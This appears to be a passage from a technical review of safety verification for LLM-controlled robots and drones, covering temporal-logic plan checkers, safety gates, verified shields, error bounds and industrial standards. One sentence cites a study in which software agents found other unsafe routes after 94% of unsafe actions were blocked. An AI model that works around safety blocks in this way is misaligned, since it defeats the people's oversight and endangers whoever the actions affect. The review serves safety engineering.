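- F p means that p holds now or at some later step.
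- p U q means that q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it.

"Never enter the closed stretch" becomes G ¬closed, where ¬ means "not", and "eventually reach the dock" becomes F dock.

Xu, Liu and Kong (2026), in *SafePilot*, give a language model a map of cities and the rule "You should have been to C and D before you go to G". The model translates the rule into a formula:

G(¬g U (c ∧ d))

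Here c, d and g mean that the driver has already reached cities C, D and G, respectively, and ∧ means "and". A human expert reviews the formula. A program called Spot then converts it into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a plan one step at a time and stores only what the rule depends on. For this rule, it stores whether the driver has reached C, D and G.

The model's first plan is A → B → C → B → F → G. The automaton rejects it at the last step because the driver has reached C but not D. SafePilot returns the plan to the model along with the rule it broke, and the model's next plan detours through D before going to G.

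Other rules state what must be true before a single step can be taken. SafePilot checks these with Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. In one task, a robot arm stacks numbered blocks and may put one block on another only if nothing is on top of the lower one. The second step of the model's plan was to put block 5 on block 3 while block 2 was still on block 3. Z3 found that this step broke the rule, and the model corrected the plan.

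SafePilot checks the whole plan because steps that are each acceptable can together lead to a dead end. For example, a rule might allow the corridor robot into a side passage from which every route to the dock crosses a closed area. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports a related problem with software agents that carry out transactions. In one study, a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe ways to proceed. In most settings, they finished fewer than one task in 20 both correctly and safely.

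Any plan that SafePilot outputs satisfies the formulas, but it may output nothing, because it gives up after a set number of attempts. The check covers a list of steps such as "drive from B to F", so it doesn't rule out a collision on the way.

### Commands that break no written rule

A plan checker can enforce only the rules it receives. Suppose someone asks a robot to take a bottle from the fridge to a person in the bedroom, and no rule mentions bottles. The checker could miss the danger if the bottle contains medicine and the person is a child.

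Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, address this with SafeGate. A language model looks for hazards in the task, the surroundings and what is known about the user. For each, it considers physical injury, psychological harm, limits on what the robot can do, and dangerous consequences after the task ends. Software matches every hazard to a human-written template. Fixed rules then determine whether to authorise the command, reject it or ask for more information.

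For an authorised command, the templates supply a contract made up of invariants, which must hold throughout the task, guards, which must hold before particular actions, and abort conditions, which stop the robot. For example, a guard might require a cup of hot coffee to have a sealed lid before the robot hands it over. SafeGate steps through the plan symbolically, tracking facts such as where the robot is and what it is holding, and uses Z3 to check the contract. It checks the same conditions again while the robot works.

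The team compared SafeGate's decisions on 230 commands with those of two earlier rule-based systems, SELP and RoboGuard, and with those of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were given only a prompt.

| System | Unsafe commands authorised | Safe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0% | 92.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 0% | 51.8% | 91.3% |
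| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0% | 12.0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 26% | 85.5% | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 39% | 74.7% | Cannot ask |

SafeGate combined caution with usefulness better than the alternatives, though it asked about ambiguous commands much less often than the two prompted models. It authorised none of the 100 unsafe commands, which bounds its error rate below about 3% for similar commands. The team that built SafeGate also wrote the benchmark, and real users may phrase dangerous requests differently.

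This comparison tested only the decision to accept a command. The evidence for the contracts comes from trials on a real robot, for which the team reports no numbers. The decision rules are predictable, but they work from a list of hazards produced by a language model, and they authorise a command by default. If the model omits a hazard, the contract has no condition for it.

### When the formula does not match the rule

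A plan can satisfy its formula and still break the rule the user had in mind. Suppose the rule is "Once the fire alarm has sounded, stay out of the lift." A correct translation is G(alarm → G ¬lift), where the arrow means "if, then". Leaving out the second G gives G(alarm → ¬lift), which keeps the robot out only while the alarm is sounding. Both formulas are syntactically valid LTL, but with the shorter one, a checker would approve a plan that enters the lift as soon as the alarm stops.

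Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck, citing one benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations were correct. Models in that benchmark translated descriptions of planning problems, not safety rules, into PDDL, a language for stating the objects, the starting state and the goal. The lower figure comes from *Planetarium* (2024), in which GPT-4o produced valid PDDL 94.4% of the time but correct PDDL only 24.8% of the time.

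The survey's range is out of date for the strongest models. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on samples of about 60 problems from the same benchmark, allowing each model up to two corrections. GPT-5.5 got 93% to 98% right, Claude Opus 4.7 got all of them right, and GPT-4.1 mini, a small older model, got 27% to 42% right. Many of the problem descriptions were already close to PDDL in structure, so everyday speech would probably be harder.

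The same large models make many more mistakes with temporal rules, which are closer to what a plan checker needs. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 1,475 formulas, expressed each in four English versions and asked models to recover the formula. They counted any logically equivalent answer as correct.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
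|---|---|---|
| New benchmark, without examples in the prompt | 67.7% | 62.8% |
| New benchmark, with examples | 69.0% | 66.8% |
| Older benchmark, without examples | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Older benchmark, with examples | 76.2% | 73.8% |
| Instructions for a wheeled robot | 48.4% | Not tested |

Software generated the new benchmark's formulas at random, and some are far more complicated than a typical safety rule. Accuracy fell as formulas became more complex, so it should be above average for short rules. However, even on the older benchmark, which has simpler formulas, both models got about a quarter wrong at best. Some errors may also lie in the English sentences, which other language models had paraphrased. People rewrote 29% of the paraphrases after checking those that every model had failed.

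The later steps were much more reliable. Bayat and colleagues could generate a controller for 97% of the robot instructions that Opus 4.7 translated correctly and the software supported, and every controller satisfied its formula.

A robot without a network connection has to use a smaller model. In *LTLGuard* (2026), the best results were 40% correct for a 7-billion-parameter model and 67% for a 12-billion-parameter one, on a different set of rules. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) replace free text generation with a series of questions that have fixed answers in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*. This suits the task because an LTL formula has a strict grammar.

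People can catch some errors. In Bayat and colleagues' system, fixed rules turn the formula back into English, and the user confirms the English version before the software builds a controller. This works only if the user notices the difference between "the robot is not in the lift" and "the robot is never in the lift again".

Even an approved formula may differ slightly from the original words. SafePilot's formula for the cities requires the driver to reach C and D at some point, because p U q is true only if q eventually holds. The English rule allows a trip that visits none of the three cities. The difference had no effect in the example, where G was one of the destinations, but the checker would reject an acceptable plan for a trip that skipped all three.

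A second language model is a weak substitute for a human reviewer. Rosa and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 mini's judgements of 24 translations with their own. The model agreed with them in only 13 cases and accepted three translations that did not match the description. A stronger model might do better.

These errors matter more when the rules change often. An expert can review the formula for a permanent rule about the stairs once, and that formula then applies to every plan. But each rule that someone tells the robot in passing needs a new translation, usually with no expert present to review it.

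### Verifying only the last step

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* presents FEARL, a method that splits the robot's controller into a large part and a small part and verifies only the small part. This avoids the difficulty of verifying a large planner and the need to translate each instruction.

The large part can be a VLA or another foundation model. It turns the camera image and the instruction into a summary of 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. The small part, the network with two layers of 32 units, takes this summary and the safety sensors' readings and chooses the action. In the indoor navigation task, the readings are 11 laser distances, and the actions are to turn left, turn right or drive forward.

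Engineers write the rules in terms of sensor readings. One rule forbids turning left or driving forward when the three leftmost distances are all 0.2 m or less. The verifier searches for inputs that make the small network break a rule. It considers every possible summary, including any misleading one the large model sends after mistaking a wall for an open door. The verifier needs a finite space to search, which the limits on the numbers provide.

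The verifier divides the input space into boxes and certifies the small network as safe in some of them. When the robot's current input lies in a certified box, the action goes straight to the motors. Elsewhere, a shield checks the action and replaces it if it breaks a rule.

| Simulated task | Certified share of inputs | Violation rate without → with shield | Success without → with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
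| Moving within a square | 99.4% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 100.0% |
| Indoor navigation, custom model | 78.9% | 1.3% → 0.0% | 73.1% → 71.3% |
| Indoor navigation, VLA | 91.2% | 2.7% → 0.0% | 80.1% → 68.2% |
| Outdoor navigation | 82.7% | 1.6% → 0.0% | 89.6% → 87.2% |

The shield removed every recorded violation, usually with little loss of success. The VLA, however, lost almost 12 percentage points of success even though the shield replaced only 1.13% of its actions. The custom indoor model had a smaller certified share and lost less than 2 points. A large certified share is therefore a poor guide to how much the shield will disturb the task. The disturbance depends on which actions the shield changes and whether the planner can recover from those changes.

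### What the FEARL certificate covers

FEARL gives the probabilistic kind of guarantee described earlier. In the simulated tasks, the target is 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified inputs break a rule. The shield does not check certified inputs, so any violation among them would reach the motors.

The 0.5% is a share of possible inputs, not of driving time. A robot in a narrow corridor gets much the same readings all day. The bound on the violation rate is the product of the 0.5%, the certified share and a factor for how heavily the robot's visits concentrate on particular inputs. For the custom indoor model, even visits would give a bound of 0.4% of steps. If the robot visited some inputs 100 times as often as it would with even visits, the bound would be 39%, which is too weak to be useful.

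The indoor rules also apply to very few inputs. Each laser distance can be anything from 0 to 3 m, so the three leftmost are all under 0.2 m in only about 0.03% of possible readings. Together, the five indoor rules cover about 1%. The guarantee limits violations as a share of all inputs, including those to which no rule applies. Violations could therefore make up 0.4% of all inputs, or two-fifths of those where a rule applies, without breaking the guarantee.

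Running the shield at every step instead would remove the 0.5% allowance. The argument for FEARL is that shields can be slow when there are many constraints and a continuous range of actions, and that verification shows before deployment where the network needs help. These are good reasons to use it on a complicated robot, but with five distance rules and three actions, checking every step would take almost no computation.

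The rules apply to single actions and don't ensure that an acceptable action will exist at the next step, so they don't form a safe set. If there are obstacles within 0.2 m on both the far left and the far right, one rule forbids turning left or driving forward, and another forbids turning right or driving forward. The robot has no action for stopping or reversing, so every action it can take breaks a rule.

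The rules can also miss an obstacle. The rays are 18 degrees apart, and no rule applies when only the middle one is short. A chair leg 4 cm wide and 10 cm straight ahead would block only that ray. The small network could then drive the robot into the leg without violating any rule the verifier had checked.

The method cannot handle rules that depend on what an object is, such as keeping a glass away from a table's edge, because laser distances do not identify objects.

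### Eighteen trips without a collision

The team also ran FEARL on a Hello Robot Stretch 2, a wheeled robot with an arm, in an area of about 2.5 by 1.8 m. The verifier certified 77.1% of inputs with a confidence of 97.6%. The robot had no collisions in 18 episodes with the shield, but collided in 5 of 18 episodes (27.8%) without it. It reached its goal in 61.1% of episodes both with and without the shield.

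This is fairly good evidence that the shield helps. If it made no difference, a gap of this size would appear by chance slightly less than 5% of the time. It is much weaker evidence that collisions are rare. If the true collision rate is p per episode and the episodes are independent, the probability of 18 in a row without a collision is (1 − p)¹⁸. The largest rate that still gives this result at least 5% of the time satisfies:

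(1 − p)¹⁸ = 0.05

The solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/18), or about 15.3%. With 95% confidence, the trials show only that the robot collides in fewer than about 15% of episodes. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 episodes without a collision, all in conditions like those the robot will work in.

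## Whether the proof's assumptions hold on a real robot

A proof covers far more than eighteen trips, but it applies to a real robot only while its assumptions hold for that robot and the people around it. When the corridor robot moves at 1.0 m/s, the proof of passive safety requires a gap of 2.36 m from a person walking at 1.6 m/s.

The table shows the gap the robot really needs when an assumption is wrong.

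| Real conditions | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Everything is as assumed | 2.36 m |
| The laser overstates the gap by 0.2 m | 2.56 m |
| The brakes slow the robot by only 0.7 m/s² | 3.26 m |
| The robot takes 0.5 s to react instead of 0.1 s | 3.40 m |
| The person runs at 3.0 m/s | 3.90 m |
| All four at once | 7.20 m |

The four errors add 3.68 m when each occurs alone and 4.84 m when they occur together, because weak brakes give a fast person more time to approach.

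### Five assumptions

The distance formula has no term for an obstacle that the robot fails to detect. A laser that scans at ankle height passes beneath a tabletop, and glass lets most of its light through. A larger margin doesn't help, because there is no distance reading to add it to. A second sensor that works on a different principle can help, such as an ultrasonic sensor, which detects echoes and can pick up glass that a laser misses. *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* (Begg, June 2026) describes a sensor of this kind for robots that work near people.

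Even when the robot detects an obstacle, it may misjudge the distance, for instance because a sensor is badly aligned. If engineers know that the error never exceeds some value e, they can add e to the required gap, as they did for the line at the top of the stairs, but e is hard to establish.

A wet floor or a heavy load can weaken the robot's braking. The robot can check for this by comparing each stop with the one its model predicts. If it measures a deceleration of only 0.7 m/s², a gap of 2.36 m is still enough as long as it drives at no more than 0.75 m/s. However, this check cannot detect a wet patch that the robot has not yet reached.

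A computer usually responds quickly but occasionally takes much longer. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses cameras to detect people near an industrial robot and orders the robot to stop. The system took 35 to 40 milliseconds on average to turn an image into a decision, depending on the scene, and 58 milliseconds in the slowest of 10,000 cycles.

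That is the slowest cycle the team measured, not a proved limit. If cycles are independent, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 take longer. At almost 30 cycles a second, a slower one could still occur every two minutes. The team therefore added a live check that triggers an emergency stop if a cycle exceeds a set time. A separate hardware timer takes over if the software freezes. With these checks, the system enforces a limit on the delay instead of assuming one.

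The remaining assumption is that people move no faster than 1.6 m/s, which is a brisk walk, and a running child would violate it. Engineers could get a statistical bound by measuring how fast people move in the corridor. If the fastest of 1,000 passers-by moved at 2.4 m/s, the engineers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of similar people move faster. But if all 1,000 were office workers, the bound would not cover a school visit.

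### Bounding the measurement error

A measurement-robust barrier function builds a bound on measurement error into a safety filter. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, credit the method to Dean, Taylor and colleagues, who developed it for robots that estimate their state with learned perception.

The corridor robot's speed rule near a wall was v ≤ γh, where h is the distance to the wall minus the required 0.35 m. The robot has only an estimate of h, written ĥ. If the estimate is wrong by at most e, the true value is at least ĥ − e, so the safe rule is:

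v ≤ γ(ĥ − e)

A laser reading of 0.85 m gives ĥ = 0.50 m. With γ = 1 per second, an error bound of 0.10 m lowers the permitted speed from 0.50 to 0.40 m/s. On more complicated robots, the correction also grows with the size of the command, because an error in the estimated state makes the command's effect uncertain.

The filter guarantees that the true state stays in the safe set as long as the error never exceeds the bound and the filter's other assumptions hold. If the error exceeds the bound, the guarantee no longer applies.

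Engineers can use conformal prediction to get such a bound from data without knowing how the sensor works. Suppose they take 99 distance readings of objects whose true distances they know, and sort the errors by size. The 95th smallest error becomes the bound. The next error has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than this, provided the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

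The 95% guarantee is an average over situations. If one reading in twenty comes from a glass door, the bound could fail at every glass door and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also applies to each reading separately. If 5% of errors exceeded the bound, a robot that takes ten readings a second would have an error that large about once every two seconds.

Readings from a moving robot are not exchangeable either, because each state depends on the one before. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, therefore use a version that adjusts as the robot moves. It replaces the fixed failure rate α with a working rate αₜ and updates it after each step:

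αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the last bound failed and 0 if it held, and λ sets how fast αₜ changes. A failure lowers αₜ, which makes the next bound more cautious. Even if conditions change, the share of failures is at most α plus an amount that shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

This limits how many failures occur but not when. After a long period of accurate predictions, αₜ is high and the bound is tight. With α and λ both at 0.05, about 20 failures in a row could then follow. At ten steps a second, they would last two seconds, long enough for the robot to hit someone who has just stepped out of a doorway.

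Huriot and colleagues apply the method to a filter that estimates, from camera images, how safe each action is. When the estimate minus its error bound is too low, the filter switches to a learned backup. The theorem limits how often the filter mispredicts its own learned safety score, but the score itself may be wrong, and nobody has proved the backup safe. The team calls this "a soft safety guarantee rather than a hard safety guarantee". In two simulated driving tasks, the adaptive filter had fewer safety violations than one with a fixed threshold.

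### Drones with unreliable positions

In July 2026, Zongo and Wei published a test of how position errors affect a learned controller. They simulated about 65 delivery drones at a time on crossing and merging routes. Once a second, a policy on each drone chose to slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. They counted a near-collision whenever two drones came within 100 m of each other.

The policy had learned from accurate satellite positioning data and rarely allowed near-collisions when the data was accurate. The researchers then added errors of up to 60 m along each axis and 2 m/s in speed, chosen to make drones look further apart and less likely to meet. Tall buildings can cause large position errors by reflecting satellite signals, and attackers can cause them deliberately.

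Both defences they compared first calculate the most dangerous situation consistent with the reported positions. If errors of up to 42 m are assumed, for example, the software shifts each drone's reported position 42 m towards the other drone in the pair along each axis. The first defence, an action filter, applies a barrier function to this worst case and overrides the policy's chosen action if it violates the function's condition. The second, an observation filter, gives the worst-case positions to the policy and lets it choose the action.

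The action filter produced no measurable improvement. The table shows the results for the observation filter with an assumed error bound of 70% of the maximum.

| Actual error, as a share of the maximum | Near-collisions per episode without a filter | With the observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.08 |
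| Average over all levels tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The filter reduced near-collisions by about 90% on average but quadrupled them when positions were accurate. A larger margin is therefore not always safer, because false positions can lead a learned policy to make worse decisions. But when the margin was small, allowing for errors of only 10% of the maximum, near-collisions stayed high once the real errors reached 25%.

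Zongo and Wei argue that the action filter did so badly because its rule covers only the next second, while the policy has learned manoeuvres that take many seconds. They still see a use for it where regulators demand proof, because a barrier function, unlike the observation filter, comes with a guarantee that does not depend on the policy.

But drones still nearly collided in these tests, even though the filter almost always had an action that satisfied its rule, so some of the guarantee's assumptions must have failed. One likely reason is that the filter assumes the other drone will hold its speed for the next second, when that drone may also speed up or slow down. The tests also gave every drone correct headings, so they did not test the assumption that headings are accurate. An attacker who could falsify headings might make a head-on approach look like a harmless crossing.

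### When the filter shares the planner's camera

Backup systems are most valuable when they fail independently. Suppose a planner overlooks a person in one encounter in 1,000, and so does the filter behind it. If the two failures are independent, both systems overlook the person in one encounter in a million.

Now suppose the planner and the filter use the same camera, and a tenth of the planner's failures are due to glare or a dirty lens. The filter fails in all of those cases too, so the combined rate is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It is especially dangerous here because the filter can't detect the person just when the planner is about to drive into them.

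Separate cameras solve only part of the problem, because two networks trained on the same images may both fail to recognise someone crouching. Wang and colleagues warn of this kind of shared failure in systems where one model both predicts the future and scores the robot's options. To show how errors can combine, they describe a hypothetical robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from view. Its model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses that path, and a delay leaves too little time to stop.

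The filter by Park and colleagues depends on the planner in a similar way, because it uses the planner's network to identify the target. If the network misidentifies a person's hand as the target with high confidence, the filter will not protect the hand. FEARL's shield uses laser distances instead, so a camera fault in the planner does not affect the shield's sensing.

Huang and colleagues run their person detector on two identical computers that monitor each other. In tests, the system detected a frozen processor in 2 milliseconds and a drop in supply voltage in 38 milliseconds. A restart takes about 40 seconds, during which the other computer continues monitoring. This protects against the failure of one computer, but if both run the same detection network, they are likely to miss the same people.

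The team set the threshold for detecting a failed sensor at two seconds to avoid false alarms. In that time, the corridor robot and a person walking towards it close a gap of 5.2 m, so the second computer must still have a working view.

### The separation distance used in industry

Factory engineers faced the same assumptions long before robots had learned planners. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, covers robots that share a workspace with people. One of its methods, speed and separation monitoring, requires the robot to stop before a person gets too close. The minimum distance is a sum of six terms:

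S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

| Term | Meaning | Corridor robot at 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops | 1.76 m |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.50 m |
| C | How far part of a body can reach past the point where the sensor detects the person | 0.85 m |
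| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | 0.10 m |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's own position | 0.05 m |
| **S** | **Total** | **3.36 m** |

The last three values are illustrative. If the system does not measure a person's speed, the specification assumes the person is moving straight towards the robot at 1.6 m/s.

The first three terms add up to 2.36 m, exactly the gap that Mitsch and colleagues' formula gives for passive safety at a constant speed. The industrial formula then adds a metre for factors the basic proof leaves out. The largest addition is for reach, because a laser at ankle height measures the distance to a person's legs, and their outstretched hand may be much closer.

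Unlike the specification, the proof shows that its distance condition is sufficient even if the robot accelerates and turns between checks. Adding the specification's C, Z_d and Z_r terms to the proved condition would combine the strengths of both.

Leaving out the distance a person walks while the robot brakes can be dangerous. Huang and colleagues use a simpler rule that omits it, multiplying the maximum closing speed by the signal delay and adding 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. For the corridor robot and a 58-millisecond delay, this gives 0.90 m. Passive safety with the same delay needs 2.25 m, because a person can walk 1.6 m while the robot brakes. The extra half of a braking distance covers only 0.25 m of that. The shortfall is smaller for a machine that stops almost instantly.

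The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, now includes this material. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, speed and separation monitoring is in part 2 of the 2025 edition, which covers complete robot installations. The Robot Report says part 1 includes the specification's design requirements for the robots themselves. ISO (2025) still describes ISO/TS 15066 as complementing the new edition. In Europe, CEN's *EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025) requires conflicting national standards to be withdrawn by March 2027.

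ISO 10218 does not cover the corridor robot if it works in an office with visitors, because part 2 excludes places open to the public. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the standard also leaves out the risks of a robot moving around. A separate ISO standard for industrial mobile robots is still a working draft.

### How reliable the safety hardware has to be

A correct distance rule does not help if the circuit that should stop the robot has failed. ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades each safety function by how often it fails dangerously, meaning it no longer protects people.

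| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 |
| b | 3 to 10 |
| c | 1 to 3 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 |

At the highest failure rate that level d allows, one robot running continuously would have a dangerous failure about every 114 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would have about nine a year. Such a failure leads to an injury only if someone needs the protection while it isn't working. IBF Solutions reports that the least powerful industrial robots now usually need only level b, while most others must meet higher requirements.

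The standard also sorts designs into categories. In category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function, so designs usually have two channels that can each stop the machine. Designers must also guard against common-cause failures, for example by separating the wiring. Huang and colleagues aim for category 3 and level d but do not claim certification.

These levels don't measure how well a network recognises people. If a camera and computer work as designed but the network fails to detect someone under a blanket, no component has failed. Huang and colleagues tested models on the harder tasks of spotting unusual objects and behaviour. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, the models averaged 0.68 and 0.75. Level d hardware would run such a model dependably but wouldn't improve its scores.

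### Law and standards for robots that learn

The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation* by BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety.

Several of its rules concern machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. The control system must not make such a machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space", which is a legal requirement for a workspace constraint. Manufacturers must make it possible to correct the machine at all times and to record data on its software's safety decisions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings in ways that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning.

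Stricter checks apply when machine learning performs the safety function itself. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of product that an outside body must assess. Two of these categories are safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, and machines with such systems built in.

A fixed speed check like ROSClaw's validator uses no machine learning, so it would not by itself put a robot in either category, even if a language model proposes the commands. A machine-learning model that detects people and triggers the brakes might do so. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is debatable whether the term covers a network that stops learning before the robot is sold. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* interprets the wording as covering AI-based safety systems in general.

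The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, exempts machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. In principle, manufacturers will then need one assessment instead of two, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

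Legged and humanoid robots have no dedicated safety standard yet. ISO is developing one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, which national standards bodies comment on. According to the draft, these robots may become unstable without power, so cutting the power is not a safe fallback. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access.

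Companies are going ahead before the standard is ready. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expected in October that humanoids would start working outside safety cages within 18 months.

None of these laws and standards requires a formal proof. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to assess risks, then remove or reduce them. If current technology cannot fully meet a requirement, the machine must come as close as possible. A proof can still help show compliance, for example with the rule that errors in control logic must not lead to hazardous situations. An assessor would also want evidence that the brakes and sensors perform as the proof assumes.

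### Is a proof about a model worth having?

Sceptics argue that proving a model safe gives little assurance about the real robot. The drone tests support them, since near-collisions continued despite a filter with a mathematical guarantee. So does Ishii's study of Autoware, in which roughly a sixth to a quarter of the simulated driving fell outside the proof's conditions. Bensalem and colleagues also point out that barrier functions' guarantees degrade when assumptions about the surroundings fail.

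A proof's assumptions are harder to satisfy in homes. Koetsier cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who describes children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects. A short list of assumptions probably couldn't cover all of these.

Defenders of proofs reply that, with a proof, engineers know exactly which assumptions to test. They can test whether a robot always stops within 0.5 m from full speed, for example, whereas the question of whether it is "safe" is too vague to test. If 300 test stops all meet that limit, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar stops would exceed it. They can run these tests on the most slippery floor with the heaviest load, without putting anyone at risk.

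The braking test results also remain useful when the planner changes, because the proof allows for any command a planner might send. Three hundred collision-free trips are evidence about only one planner, and a new language model would require new trips. This is a strong practical argument for testing the braking on robots whose planners are updated often.

Engineers can also use the assumptions to limit where and how a robot operates. Bensalem and colleagues describe a care robot whose software checks whether the surroundings match those its guarantees cover. The robot may enter a dimly lit corridor only at reduced speed, and it stays out of a room where a clinical procedure is under way.

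The defenders' argument is convincing for brakes and delays, which engineers can measure directly. It is weaker for perception, because nobody can list every object and lighting condition that might make a camera fail. It also fails for any assumption that nobody wrote down. The corridor proof treats the floor as level and the load as stable, and braking tests on a level floor would not reveal that a tall stack of boxes topples when the robot stops. Trials of the complete robot might reveal this, so engineers need them even when every listed assumption has passed its test.
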